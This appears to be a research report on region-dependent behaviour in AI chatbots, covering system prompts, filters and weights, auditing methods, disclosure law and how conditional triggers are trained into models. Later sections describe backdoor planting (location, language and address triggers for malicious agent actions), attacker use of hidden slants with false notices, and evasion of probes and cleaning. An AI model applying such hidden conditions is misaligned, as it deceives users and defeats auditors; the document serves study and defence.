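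A system prompt can affect regional behaviour without mentioning a region. With no added system prompt, 37.1% of answers from the American models relied on a single country's rules. The other answers compared several countries, stayed general or, rarely, did not answer the question. With an instruction to give only one answer in the system prompt, the figure rose to 75.6%. For the Chinese models it rose from 44.4% to 71.7%. An operator might add such an instruction to keep answers short, and an auditor who searched the prompt for country names would not notice it.

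Rules in a system prompt are also loosely enforced, because the model has to interpret them. It may apply an instruction to the wrong request, or a user may persuade it not to follow one. Even a prompt that only states the user's location can have side effects. Col and Chan found that Llama brought the user's country into answers that had nothing to do with place.

### Post-trained weights

In February 2026 OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Albergotti's Semafor article *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026). G42 is an AI conglomerate chaired by the UAE president's brother. OpenAI planned to adapt an existing model through post-training because training a new one would cost too much. The adapted model would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content.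 One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the model would follow the monarchy's political line.

The public in the UAE would continue to get the global version of ChatGPT. Where Emirati law prohibits content, OpenAI planned to restrict the answer and tell the user it had done so. Albergotti does not say whether a filter, a prompt or the weights would apply these restrictions. Officials would get a separate model with a political outlook trained into it, and Albergotti mentions notices only for the public version.

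A separate regional model needs no region signal in its input. Choosing that model meets the regional condition, and the model may then answer every user the same way. An auditor who tested it with matched prompts, one from a user in Abu Dhabi and one from a user in Oslo, might find no difference and wrongly conclude that it had no regional rule. To find the rule, the auditor would have to compare the model with the global version. If someone copied the weights and ran them in Norway, the model would keep its political line, as copies of DeepSeek's R1 kept their restrictions.

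Users can also evade a rule in the weights. Albergotti notes that they can jailbreak a model (word requests so that it ignores its restrictions) or run an unrestricted open model on their own computer instead.

### Why region signals are unreliable

Every layer that depends on the user's country must determine it, and the usual signals are all indirect. A service looks up the user's network address in a database that links addresses to countries. A virtual private network (VPN) relays the user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the service looks up that server's address instead. Travellers can cause the same error by accident, because a phone abroad often connects to the internet through its home network.

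A block based on the account's country is no more secure. When Apple first withheld Apple Intelligence from the European Union, users could get it by creating an American App Store account, according to heise online's *Apple devices from China*. Apple's block for China depended on where the device was sold, which users cannot change in the settings. This made it harder to evade, but it also blocked people it wasn't meant for. 9to5Mac described a reader who bought an iPhone while visiting China and still could not use the features after leaving.

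The rule that Apple announced in October 2026 combines several signals. As 爱范儿 sets it out, an iPhone gets the mainland version if

$$
H \lor \big(L \land (K \lor N)\big)
$$

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". *H* means that the phone was bought in mainland China, *L* that it is there now, *K* that its Apple account has a mainland billing address, and *N* that nobody has signed in to an account. A phone bought on the mainland keeps this version when it goes abroad. Applied to some imaginary users, the rule gives these results:

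| User | Mainland version? |
|---|---|
| Lives in Shanghai with a phone bought there | Yes |
| Emigrated from Shanghai to Toronto and kept the phone | Yes |
| Moved from Toronto to Shanghai with a Canadian phone and account | No |
| Visits Shanghai with a Canadian phone and signs out of the account | Yes |

The emigrant in Toronto has the Chinese version and the Canadian living in Shanghai does not. The rule is meant to work this way, but "users in China" would poorly describe the people it affects.

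Published versions of the conditions also differ. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026) leaves out the signed-out case. An earlier Apple manual for using Qwen on Mac computers required a mainland device, a mainland account and presence in the mainland all at once. 王's *苹果中国官网，已删除Apple智能接入阿里千问手册* (2026) reported this in August, after Apple had deleted the page. The manual concerned a different product, so Apple may not have changed its mind. Still, an auditor would need a dated declaration for each product to know which condition to test.

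Models infer location from language, although language is an especially poor guide to it. The following figures from Wang and Suresh give the share of answers that relied on the rules of the country in question, even though no prompt named a country.

| Models and language of the prompt | Country whose rules the answer used | No added system prompt | Told to give one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models, English | United States | 29.2% | 69.6% |
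| American models, Chinese | China | 42.9% | 58.8% |
| Chinese models, English | United States | 16.1% | 81.1% |
| Chinese models, Chinese | China | 61.7% | 46.1% |

All seven models applied Chinese rules more often when prompted in Chinese and American rules more often when prompted in English. A Chinese speaker who has lost a job in Germany could ask about unemployment insurance and get a fluent explanation of the Chinese system. Immigrants, foreign students and people who grew up speaking a second language at home are the most exposed to this mistake, and they may know too little about local institutions to notice it. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user is, or state at the start which country its answer covers.

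The prompts were shorter and less detailed than most real questions, and one person labelled all the answers, although a second coder agreed with 83% of the labels in a sample of 150. The study cannot identify the cause. Training data, later feedback, translation differences and hidden provider instructions are all possible, but hidden instructions cannot be the whole explanation because three of the seven models ran on the researchers' own machines and showed the same pattern. Unless a developer has declared that the language of a question affects which country's law the model describes, this pattern is an undeclared condition, and probably one that nobody planted.

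### What an auditor can switch off

An outside tester can change the region signal and see what happens, as the Associated Press did with an account in California. An auditor with the operator's cooperation can also change the layers. In the running example, the auditor sends the poll request as a user in country A but replaces that country's output filter, *g_A*, with country B's, *g_B*, and keeps everything else the same. If the figures appear, country A's filter was blocking them.

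Replacing one component at a time can miss a rule that the company enforces in two places. If a filter and the system prompt both block poll figures, removing only one of them leaves the figures blocked. The equation has four replaceable components outside the weights (the input filter, the choice of model, the system prompt and the output filter), so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of country A's and country B's settings. An auditor can test all 16 on each important request, repeating each combination because the answers vary.

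Where access is blocked, the auditor may need a local account, or a phone bought in the country, to reach the service at all. The auditor also has to record which versions were tested, because Apple's filter updates itself and Alibaba replaces its Qwen models, so a result applies only to those versions.

A rule in the weights can look like a rule in the prompt if it is triggered by the country line in the system prompt. When the auditor deletes that line, the assistant stops omitting unfavourable facts about the candidate, but the line only states where the user is. The instruction to omit those facts is somewhere else, and if the filters are off, it must be in the weights. The slanted answers could return as soon as a user mentions living in country A.

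Unlike a rule in a filter or prompt, a rule in the weights can't be switched off separately, because the same weights also produce the model's other behaviour. Replacing the whole model changes far more than the rule. The developer may have saved a copy from before post-training, but that copy will also lack most of the model's ordinary refusals and its training in conversation. For a regional model like the one planned for the UAE, the global version is a closer comparison, though the auditor would still have to separate a change in political outlook from a change in dialect. The developer could also retrain the model to remove the rule, but the rule might survive, as the backdoors in the Sleeper Agents study did.

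## What companies and the law disclose about regional rules

An auditor who finds a regional rule in a prompt, a filter or the weights still needs the company's declaration to compare it with. Such declarations have no standard form, and companies now publish mostly general promises and product announcements.

### What a declaration should contain

A usable declaration has six entries for each rule. For the poll rule in the running example, the company could fill them in like this:

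| Entry | Poll rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | The system prompt gives country A, taken from the user's account; a national election is less than 48 hours away; the user asks for opinion-poll figures |
| Changed behaviour | The assistant withholds all figures from polls on that election, including old ones, but still explains how polling works |
| Legal basis | The relevant article of the electoral law, and the company's view that a chatbot's reply counts as publication |
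| Notice to the user | A sentence in the same answer that names the law and the kind of information withheld |
| Layer | An instruction in the system prompt, with nothing trained into the weights |
| Date and version | In force since 1 March, for model version 4 and the system prompt of that date |

The condition has to name the region signal, because an account country and a network address pick out different people. It also has to specify which location counts. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers at the Oversight Board, an expert body that Meta created and funds to rule on its content decisions, asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer for a protest against the King of Thailand. The model refused and cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia and most of the servers were in the United States. A declaration that refers only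 to "local law" could therefore mean the law where the user is, where the servers are, or in the country under discussion.

The description of the changed behaviour should be narrow enough for a tester to decide whether a request falls under it. "Election content" is too broad, but "figures from opinion polls on this election" is about right. The entry for the layer matters most to a business that downloads the weights, since it needs to know whether the rule comes with them. A company can reasonably withhold some details. For example, publishing a filter's full word list would help people evade it, so the company might publish the filter's scope and show the list only to auditors.

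### OpenAI's commitments for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) contains unusually specific promises about regional versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI says localisation may affect ChatGPT's language or tone but cannot change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds.

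The poll rule could meet this standard, but the candidate rule would violate it in two ways, by changing the balance of facts and by giving no notice.

These promises cover only OpenAI's direct consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Other companies also build products on OpenAI's models, and organisations buy ChatGPT subscriptions for their staff or students. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) encourages both groups to follow the same principles but does not require it. OpenAI reasons that users can always get a transparent experience from its consumer products, but that won't help someone who has no reason to suspect that an answer is incomplete.

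It is not always clear whether OpenAI's promises for consumer products cover a particular product. As part of its education service, OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that is adapted to the local curriculum. This looks like an organisation's subscription, so the promises may not cover it. The model that OpenAI discussed for officials in the United Arab Emirates would not be a consumer product either. A shorter list of red lines applies to every deployment. It rules out using the models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or eroding participation in civic processes, but it includes no promise to label omissions.

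The two documents also differ on legal compliance. In the Model Spec, OpenAI says that localisation should never override its more important rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance", but the February statement does not repeat this exception. If a country's law required chatbots to describe a disputed province as undisputed national territory, the Model Spec's exception might allow ChatGPT to do so. Under the February statement, ChatGPT could leave the subject out or add a labelled official position, but it could not change the facts. OpenAI has not explained which document would prevail.

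Of the six entries, OpenAI's promise covers the notice to the user and part of the legal basis. OpenAI does not list the countries, laws or topics involved, how it determines where a user is, which layer applies the restriction, or which models are affected. A tester can therefore check whether an answer carries a label, but has no list of answers that should carry one. If ChatGPT gives a thin answer without a label, there may be no legal restriction, or ChatGPT may have failed to mention one. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so a mismatch could just be a training failure.

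### What other developers publish

Other companies have disclosed different parts of a declaration. xAI described the changed behaviour in Grok's geoblock fairly precisely but did not name the countries, the laws or the mechanism. Apple has specified in detail who receives the mainland China version but has not listed what that version withholds.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even when it cannot say why. Businesses that build on Claude cannot switch this off. The rule applies more widely than OpenAI's promise because it covers other companies' products. But users learn less from it, because a refusal without a reason does not reveal whether a law, a business's preference or a safety rule was responsible. The rule was not written with regional restrictions in mind.

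Terms of use disclose little about how models handle regional rules. According to the Oversight Board, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all instruct their users not to violate local laws. These terms govern what users may do but don't establish how the model will behave when a law conflicts with a user's request. The Board found it unclear what principles the companies apply in that situation.

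Some developers also publish reports on their dealings with governments. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) compares several of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both count the government requests they receive for users' prompts and the models' replies, how many they comply with, and the accounts affected. These figures concern surveillance of users, so they would not include a request to make a chatbot avoid a topic. OpenAI separately publishes its policy on government requests to remove or restrict content, which includes an assessment of the effect on human rights. OpenAI says there that it may tell users about such a request unless the law forbids it, which is weaker than the February promise to label every legal omission.

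By one measure, AI developers are disclosing less overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may reflect a harder test and a different group of companies, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index measures transparency as a whole, so a company could score well without disclosing any regional rule.

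### The US proposal on undisclosed steering

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on deceptive business conduct, proposed in July 2026 to apply that ban to companies that secretly steer their models' answers. In its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC reasons that companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems, and so imply that the systems give the best answers the technology allows. Consumers rely on this. The FTC cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, according to the law firm Steptoe in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. The FTC concludes that a company that steers its system towards some other goal without telling users is likely to be deceiving them.

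The company's motive makes no difference. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the FTC's examples of hidden steering, including adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. Mistakes caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception on their own, and the FTC does not object to blocking illegal content.

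Compliance with a state law is no defence either. The FTC's main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says pressures companies to alter answers that might lead to discriminatory outcomes. The FTC argues in its announcement that federal law "impliedly" preempts such a state law, meaning that federal law prevails wherever the two conflict.

A company can avoid the problem by telling users what it is doing. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) requires the company to make clear that it is prioritising goals other than those users asked for or would expect. A clause in the terms of service is not enough, and the notice must be more prominent the further the behaviour departs from what users expect. Steptoe points out that the FTC gives little further guidance on what notice would be adequate.

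Suppose country A in the running example were an American state. The FTC would probably not consider the poll rule deceptive, since the assistant announces it in the answer. It would probably consider the candidate rule deceptive, even if a state law required it. But a company might be able to satisfy the FTC with a permanent banner saying that its assistant puts compliance with state law ahead of accuracy. Users would then know that some answers were altered but not which ones, and an auditor would have no stated scope to test.

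Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments* (2026), from three American groups that campaign on free expression and technology, argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The groups contend that a language model has no neutral state for a company to alter. Pretraining reproduces statistical patterns in text, which are not the same as the truth, and post-training requires developers to choose which answers are better. An agency that decides which of these choices suppress accuracy is judging the content of speech. The groups compare this to an agency making newspapers carry a disclaimer whenever it thinks they have put ideology ahead of accuracy. A later administration could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

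This is a serious objection to a general standard of accuracy. It has less force against a duty to declare regional differences, which needs no neutral baseline because the answers a company gives in two places can be compared without deciding which is correct. A duty to publish the differences would still compel a company to speak, so American courts might examine it closely. The three groups do accept that some transparency measures would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than the FTC's proposal.

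Other objections concern the FTC's powers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) argues that the agency has not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone, and that it has no authority to override one. Spencer Fane warns that a future administration could use the same theory against state laws it dislikes for the opposite reasons.

The conflict with Colorado may also be narrower than the proposal suggests. The state had already replaced its original law with one that measures bias by existing civil rights laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Colorado's attorney general has agreed not to enforce either version until the state finishes writing the detailed rules and a court decides whether to suspend the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado narrows its AI law*.

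The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version of its proposed policy statement by early December 2026. Comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the official record still listed the document as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would only set out how the agency interprets existing law and would create no new duty by itself.

### Duties in China and the European Union

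China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm with the authorities. The registration numbers on Apple's permits in October 2026 are a recent result of this system.

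The Measures also prohibit services from generating certain content, including content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. A provider that discovers prohibited output must stop it, correct the problem through steps such as further training of the model, and report it. This encourages companies to train restrictions into the model's weights, and copies of the model can then retain those restrictions when used outside the services that the Measures cover.

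Most of the disclosure under these rules goes to the regulator. A provider must publicly state the intended users and uses of its service, but the Measures do not require it to list the topics that the model avoids. The material that users do not see can be detailed. TC260-003, a Chinese technical standard from 2024, asks providers to keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The two sets come close to what an auditor would want, because they mark out where the restriction applies and where it should stop.

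Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI. The article supports research and calls for stronger risk monitoring, but it gives users no right to learn which answers a provider has restricted.

The European Union's AI Act does not expressly require companies to disclose regional differences in a model's answers. Companies must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Developers of general-purpose models must also document each model's capabilities and limitations for businesses that build on it, although many open-source models are exempt. A restriction trained into the weights arguably counts as a limitation. But the Act's list of what the documentation must include does not mention regional behaviour, and the documentation goes to businesses and regulators, not the public.

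European law is stricter about posts on social media. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a user's post must normally tell the user why, including the legal ground if it considers the post illegal and, where relevant, the territory where the restriction applies. If a platform hides a post containing poll figures from users in one member state, the person who posted it should learn where it is hidden and under what law. This duty protects people whose own content a platform restricts, so it does not cover a chatbot that leaves the same figures out of an answer it writes itself.

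### The Oversight Board's recommendations

The Oversight Board found that AI models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments as permissive ones. It then recommended that AI companies adopt practices that social media companies developed under similar pressure. The Board could not identify the cause of the difference. Suzor writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects, without any deliberate censorship.

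The Board's first recommendation is that companies disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to deployment. They should also publish a policy for handling government demands that conflict with international human rights law. The Board wants companies to look for, report and correct restrictions their models have learned by accident. Companies should also give standard documentation to businesses and governments that build on their models.

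The Board asks for more notice to users than OpenAI has promised. It says a notice should appear when a legal restriction, a company policy, a formal government request or informal government pressure has influenced an answer, and that the notice should identify the country and the restriction. OpenAI has promised to label only omissions that the law requires. That promise would not apply if an official phoned the company and asked it to tone down criticism of a minister, because no law would require the change.

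Detailed notices have a precedent. In 2024, on the Board's recommendation, Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts because of a government request. A platform that removes a post can record which rule it applied and who asked for the removal, and a chatbot filter can keep a similar record. But a model whose weights make it less likely to mention a subject produces no such record, and the operator may not know that anything is missing from the answer.

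A model's own explanation for a refusal can be wrong. In the Board's tests, some models cited a general policy against criticising named world leaders, then wrote the same kind of criticism of Donald Trump or King Charles III. A company that wants accurate notices would therefore have to base them on its own records and tests rather than on the model's explanations.

### Requests to 16 government agencies

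The Board also tried to learn about official pressure from governments. In 2026 it sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether they had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts, to obtain models' replies, to have a model produce or withhold specific information, or to have it promote or avoid particular opinions or factual claims. It also asked for the legal justification and for examples. None of the agencies supplied the requested information. Asare-Kyei, who is a member of the Board, describes the replies:

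| Reply | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Did not have the information or a relevant policy | All six in Brazil, the one in Germany, three of four in India, and the UK's Home Office and Ofcom |
| Too expensive to answer; no reply to a narrower request | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| No relevant policy; would not confirm or deny holding the rest | Metropolitan Police, UK |
| Exempt because of commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property | Election Commission of India |
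| No formal response | South Africa's communications department |

Twelve of the 16 agencies are in the first row, and their answers may be true. An agency that has never asked a company to change a chatbot's answers has no records to hand over. But officials might also have made such requests by telephone or through another department, and we can't tell from the replies which is the case. India's Election Commission cited trade secrets, which would be an odd reason to withhold records that do not exist, so its reply suggests more strongly that there are some. Still, an agency may cite an exemption without first searching its files, and the Commission kept to its refusal when the Board appealed.

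The Board chose countries that had accessible procedures for such requests and whose governments often ask social media companies to remove content or supply data. This made sense for a first attempt, but the sample leaves out China and the United Arab Emirates, where there is more evidence of political conditions on chatbots. For those countries, outsiders have to rely on companies' disclosures, leaked plans and tests of the models.

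### What secrecy and vagueness leave out

A secrecy order can force a company to leave the legal basis, the notice to users and perhaps the changed behaviour itself out of its declaration. OpenAI's February statement does not address this case. The statement's promise to explain every omission made for legal reasons would conflict with the order, and OpenAI's policy on government requests allows the company to stay silent where the law requires it.

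Companies could still report such orders in aggregate if governments allowed it. American companies already publish the number of secret national-security demands they receive for user data, in broad ranges such as 0 to 499. A similar figure for restrictions on a model's output would at least let an auditor see that the published list was incomplete, though not which answers to test. A sudden rise would be worth investigating.

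OpenAI says localisation includes "respecting local laws". This phrase does not specify whether the company follows a law that the courts have not enforced for decades, or a ministry's letter with no legal force. It also does not specify whether the company restricts only what the law forbids or restricts more to be safe.

Companies leave some restrictions out of their declarations because they don't know about them. If the assistant in the running example learned from slanted training data to favour the candidate, the company could publish every instruction it wrote and every government request it received without disclosing the candidate rule.

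## How training puts a regional condition into the weights

A model learns the rules in its weights from examples, and these rules may differ from the ones its developer intended.

### Teaching a condition by example

Suppose the company in the running example trains the poll rule into the weights. Its training data would include several kinds of example:

| Kind of example | Country given | Next election | Request | Target answer |
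|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | A | Tomorrow | Latest poll figures | Withholds the figures and says so |
| Near miss | A | In three weeks | Latest poll figures | Gives the figures |
| Near miss | B | Tomorrow | Latest poll figures | Gives the figures |
| Near miss | A | Tomorrow | How polling works | Explains it |
| Ordinary data | Any | Any | A translation, or a bug in some code | Answers as before |

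During fine-tuning, a program calculates how probable the model finds each target answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. Li and colleagues express the aim as minimising the sum of two errors:

$$
\min_\theta \; \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_o}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \Big]
$$

*D_c* contains the examples where the condition holds, and *D_o* contains all the others, including the near misses in the poll example. 𝔼 is an average, ℓ measures how far the model's output *f_θ(x)* is from the target answer *y*, and λ sets how much the conditional examples count. Minimising the first error preserves the model's normal behaviour, and minimising the second teaches the new behaviour.

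Any pattern that separates the two sets of examples will reduce the error, so the near misses largely determine which rule the model learns. If the company left out the example from three weeks before the vote, "country A and polls" would fit the data as well as the real rule, and the model might withhold figures all year. Lamerton and Roger saw behaviour spread beyond its intended condition in this way in the model they trained without near misses. Huang and colleagues trained agents to misbehave for users in Reykjavik and two other places. They mixed the malicious examples with an equal number of normal ones that drew on 125 city variants.

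A model can learn a simple condition from little data. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 examples with a marker and 200 without, which took about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. For that model and a Qwen model, 10 to 20 marked examples were nearly enough.

Developers can also plant a condition during pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models whose developers added harmless triggers so that other researchers could study them. Each altered text began in English, continued with three Latin words, and then switched to French or German. The developers used 25,600 such texts for each language. The French trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model and 99.3% in the 24-billion-parameter model.

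Larger models do not seem to need many more examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports this result, and its experiments included a switch from English to German. But there is a lower limit. *LLM Forensics* also tested Apertus, another model family with a planted German trigger. Its developers had used only 50 conversations, repeated twice, and the trigger did not work reliably in preliminary tests.

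### The same method serves a compliance team and an attacker

An attacker could build the hidden rule about the candidate by following the same procedure with different target answers. The compliance team needs near misses to keep its rule within the law. Near misses would also help the attacker, because testers would more easily notice a slant that also appeared in country B or in answers about other candidates. The attacker and the compliance team would minimise the same formula, which has no term for a rule's purpose or whether anyone permitted it.

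The target answers would probably differ in that only the compliance team's announce a restriction, but an attacker could add a false notice.

Legitimate rules can also interfere with each other. When Li and colleagues trained four useful conditional behaviours into one model, Llama and Qwen learned all four almost perfectly, but in Gemma-2-9B the rule that unlocked medical answers worked much less often than when it was trained alone. A company that trains rules for many countries into the same weights could have this problem, and testing each rule separately before combining them would not reveal it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how training can also produce conditions that nobody planned.

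### Two studies of the Gaperon trigger

Rules trained by the same method may not work the same way inside the model. Two 2026 studies looked at how Gaperon carries out its language switch. Both come from the French research institute Inria and share several authors, so they are not independent.

In Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, the researchers examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They concentrated on attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 of them. To find the heads that matter for the trigger, the researchers used activation patching, which works like swapping one part between two machines:

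1. They ran the model on English passages followed by the real trigger and recorded each head's average output.
2. They ran it again with a fake trigger, a Latin phrase of the same length that has no effect.
3. During the second run, they replaced one head's output with the recorded average and checked whether a French continuation became more likely.

For a head *h* and the first token *y* of a French continuation, the effect is

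$$
\Delta_h = \log p\,(y \mid x_{\text{fake}},\ \text{output of } h \text{ replaced}) \;-\; \log p\,(y \mid x_{\text{fake}})
$$

The researchers then repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing passages in French with passages in English, to identify the heads that the model normally uses to track the output language. They compared the ten most important heads from each list using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and two languages, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Chance would give an index below 0.01. The models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no planted triggers, so planting the triggers did not create these heads. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger works through the model's existing language components.

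Disabling the shared heads gave a weaker result than their other checks. It made the models much worse at predicting German text but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has redundant ways of producing it.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, numbered 0 to 31. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token of the input, with no single head contributing more than about 3% of the effect. The model also learned a broader condition than its developers planted. Four rearrangements of the three words worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70%.

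The signal then becomes hard to detect. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, at each layer to tell from the activations whether the text was French or English. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. They classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, although disrupting the last token's activations at any of those layers stopped the switch to French. In the final layer, a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, turned the signal into French words and accounted for just over 60% of the effect.

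### Do the two findings conflict?

The two conclusions mostly concern different stages of the model. The probes missed the signal in the middle layers, while the shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues highlight for French are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. According to the later study, the final layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French the same way, which supports the claim that the trigger uses existing language components. The model therefore seems to recognise the trigger in a separate stage and carry a signal that language probes miss, then use its usual components to write French.

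The studies disagree somewhat about the role of the attention heads in layers 27 and 30. The later study attributes 22% of the effect to attention in layer 17 and most of the rest to the final feed-forward block, which leaves little for those heads. Disabling them also had only a weak effect in French. The evidence for shared machinery is therefore stronger for the final layer than for these heads.

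Probes trained on ordinary French failed to detect a middle-layer signal that was still necessary for the switch. This result is firmer than the claim that the signal lies in a separate subspace. The researchers describe the signal as orthogonal, or at right angles, to the direction that normally distinguishes French from English, but their own measurements show that this direction is unstable in the middle layers, where different pairs of sentences give different directions.

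*LLM Forensics* also distinguishes parts of the model that react to the trigger from parts that cause the switch. Its researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. In layer 15, one attention feature identified triggered prompts perfectly, but removing the attention features selected in that run did nothing to stop the switch. Removing selected features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, cut the rate of French output from 82% to 3%. An auditor could therefore find a reliable sign of a trigger in a part of the model that does not control the behaviour.

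### Location, network-address, language and register triggers

Gaperon's trigger is a meaningless phrase, while a regional rule responds to information that the model needs for other purposes. Huang and colleagues' August 2026 study of agents is closer to a regional rule. They used locations, network addresses, languages and register (formal, bureaucratic wording) as triggers. When the agent detected a trigger, they taught it to write a fixed sentence, such as "Magic location detected!", and then carry out the malicious action. The sentence let the researchers measure recognition and action separately, though a real attacker would leave it out.

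They then tested cleaning, meaning further training intended to remove a hidden condition, by planting a second, known backdoor over the first. In 15 of the 115 experiments the second backdoor failed to take hold. The other 100 ended as follows:

| Result for the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased: the trigger almost never led to the original action | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still reacted to the trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 |
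| Weakened: some of the original behaviour remained | 10 |
| Persisted: the trigger still led to the original action | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action in at least half of the tests. For example, a model that once deleted files when the user was in a certain city might now transfer money instead, and a test that checked only for deleted files would wrongly pass the model.

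The original backdoor never persisted when the two backdoors had triggers of the same type, such as two locations or two languages. All 15 persistent cases came from pairs with different types of trigger. However, triggers of the same type also shared a detection sentence. Huang and colleagues think this sentence explains the result, because the second round of training attaches a new action to it. A regional rule without such a sentence might behave differently.

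In one comparison, the agent learned a French-language trigger across a wide range of training settings, but it learned the network-address trigger reliably only within a narrower range. This may be because recognising any address in a block is harder than recognising a language. Removing the address trigger was also the least effective way to remove other backdoors. Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors together and then trained the model to ignore one of them. This also removed the others in 52 of 60 cases, but the failures were concentrated among models trained to ignore the address trigger. In one of these, a French-language trigger for transferring money still worked every time.

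Persistence also depended on which AI model wrote the training examples. Huang and colleagues retrained five persistent backdoors using example conversations from a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but cleaning erased four of the five. With only five cases, the result is tentative, but it suggests that if two companies trained the same rule, one version could last much longer than the other.

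Removing the malicious action did not always remove the model's recognition of the trigger. In one set of runs, the researchers trained the agent to acknowledge the second backdoor's trigger and then decline the malicious action, and it still recognised the trigger every time. In another model, which no longer misbehaved, they still found traces of the original trigger in the activations of the intermediate layers. Whether later training could reconnect those traces to a harmful action is untested.

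All of these experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same simulated environment. Each condition also had only one part, such as "the user is in Reykjavik", while the poll rule requires a country, a date and a type of request.

### Would cleaning remove a declared rule too?

Suppose the company discovers the candidate rule and retrains the model to remove it. The company wants to keep the declared poll rule, which is in the same weights and depends on the same country line in the system prompt.

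Removing one condition can remove others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight mostly harmless conditions in Llama and Qwen models, including switches to French, German, capital letters and a fixed sentence. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German switch also removed the French one, as did removing either condition that changed letter case. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language switch planted in pretraining removed the other. Further training on ordinary text alone had no such effect.

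Bouger and colleagues also measured how each round of training changed the model's activations. Removing one condition tended to remove a second when it changed the activations in much the same way as removing the second directly. This similarity might well hold for a hidden rule and a declared rule that share a region signal. But every trigger in these experiments was three rare words, unlike a country name, so the models may simply have learned to ignore strings of rare words.

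A declared rule's standard notice might help the rule survive attempts to remove conditions from the model. In the same experiments, conditions that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly remained when the researchers removed other conditions. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found a related pattern in two models with 4 billion parameters. Their method edits the weights directly, and the tested backdoors it had the most difficulty removing were those that produced a standard refusal, as many declared regional rules do.

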